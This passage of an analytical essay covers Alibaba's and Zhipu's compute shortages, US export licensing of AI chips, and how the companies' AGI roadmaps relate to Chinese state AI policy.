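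According to iFeng, Chinese developers have usually trained their models on foreign chips and run them on domestic ones. Alibaba has begun to change this by training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its own chip company. Geopolitechs noted that Alibaba had already used its own chips for smaller models since early 2025. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much of the new training runs on T-Head's chips or how fast the training is, so it is too early to say that the company no longer needs foreign chips. In the first quarter of 2027, T-Head plans to start mass-producing a chip with three times the computing performance of its current one.

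Chinese AI companies are losing their main way around the chip shortage. ChinaTalk reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were mostly seeking access to Nvidia chips outside mainland China, because Huawei wasn't making enough of its Ascend chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need a licence to obtain advanced AI chips if they might supply computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already supplying them have 90 days to get a licence.

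Three days later, Wu said that Alibaba might reduce its total investment and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. He lowered the cloud business's growth target for the next year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. At those rates, cloud revenue after one year would be 3% to 13% lower than planned. The securities firm Mizuho called this a delay that didn't change the case for investing in Alibaba. That seems fair as far as revenue is concerned.

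The effect on research could be larger. Alibaba earns money immediately from a chip that serves customers, but may earn nothing from one that tests a new training method. When chips are scarce, it has to choose between these uses, and Wu hasn't said how it will. If Alibaba reserves chips for experiments while turning away paying customers, that will be much stronger evidence of commitment than its spending so far.

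Zhipu has faced a similar choice. It said demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026. Between the start of the year and August, it roughly doubled its average price for access to its models, while its research spending continued to rise. The higher prices held back some demand and helped pay for more computing power, so they supported both research and revenue.

### How the roadmaps fit state policy

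Chinese government policy emphasizes using AI more than reaching AGI. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy whom ChinaTalk quotes, observed that the national "AI+" policy of 2025 doesn't cite AGI as the driver of the changes it seeks and focuses relatively little on frontier AI. It is mainly about using roughly today's AI for the Communist Party's economic, social and political goals.

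The middle stages of the companies' roadmaps fit this policy well. Wu's autonomous action and Zhipu's Co-work would put agents into offices, factories and hospitals. Zhipu's interest in token consumption also matches what Fortune (2026) describes as China's goal of a "token economy", built on efficient open models and practical applications. *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, published by the Beijing Municipal Government, presents Zhipu as an AGI company and lists government services, finance, manufacturing and healthcare as uses of its model, so local officials apparently see no conflict between pursuing AGI and practical applications.

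Wu's last stage goes well beyond the policy. Wang notes that Alibaba avoided grand public visions for years after regulators stopped its affiliate Ant from listing in 2020. Wu probably wouldn't have devoted a keynote to superintelligence if he had expected officials to object. The speech may therefore be evidence that the state tolerates the goal, but it isn't evidence that the state shares it.

Researchers on China disagree about how much AGI matters there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrast China's priority on long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also argues that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. NBC's article, however, challenges the assumption that China cares only about applications.

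Much of this disagreement disappears once the government and the companies are considered separately, since Beijing can want AI in factories while Tang wants superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument is strongest as an account of national strategy, while the budgets are evidence of the companies' own aims.

The two could still conflict over chips. If officials directed scarce domestic chips to hospitals and factories, Alibaba and Zhipu would have fewer for training, and their later stages would be harder to reach whatever Wu and Tang believed. If officials instead reserved chips for very large training runs with no immediate use, the claim that the Chinese state is interested only in applications would be much harder to defend.
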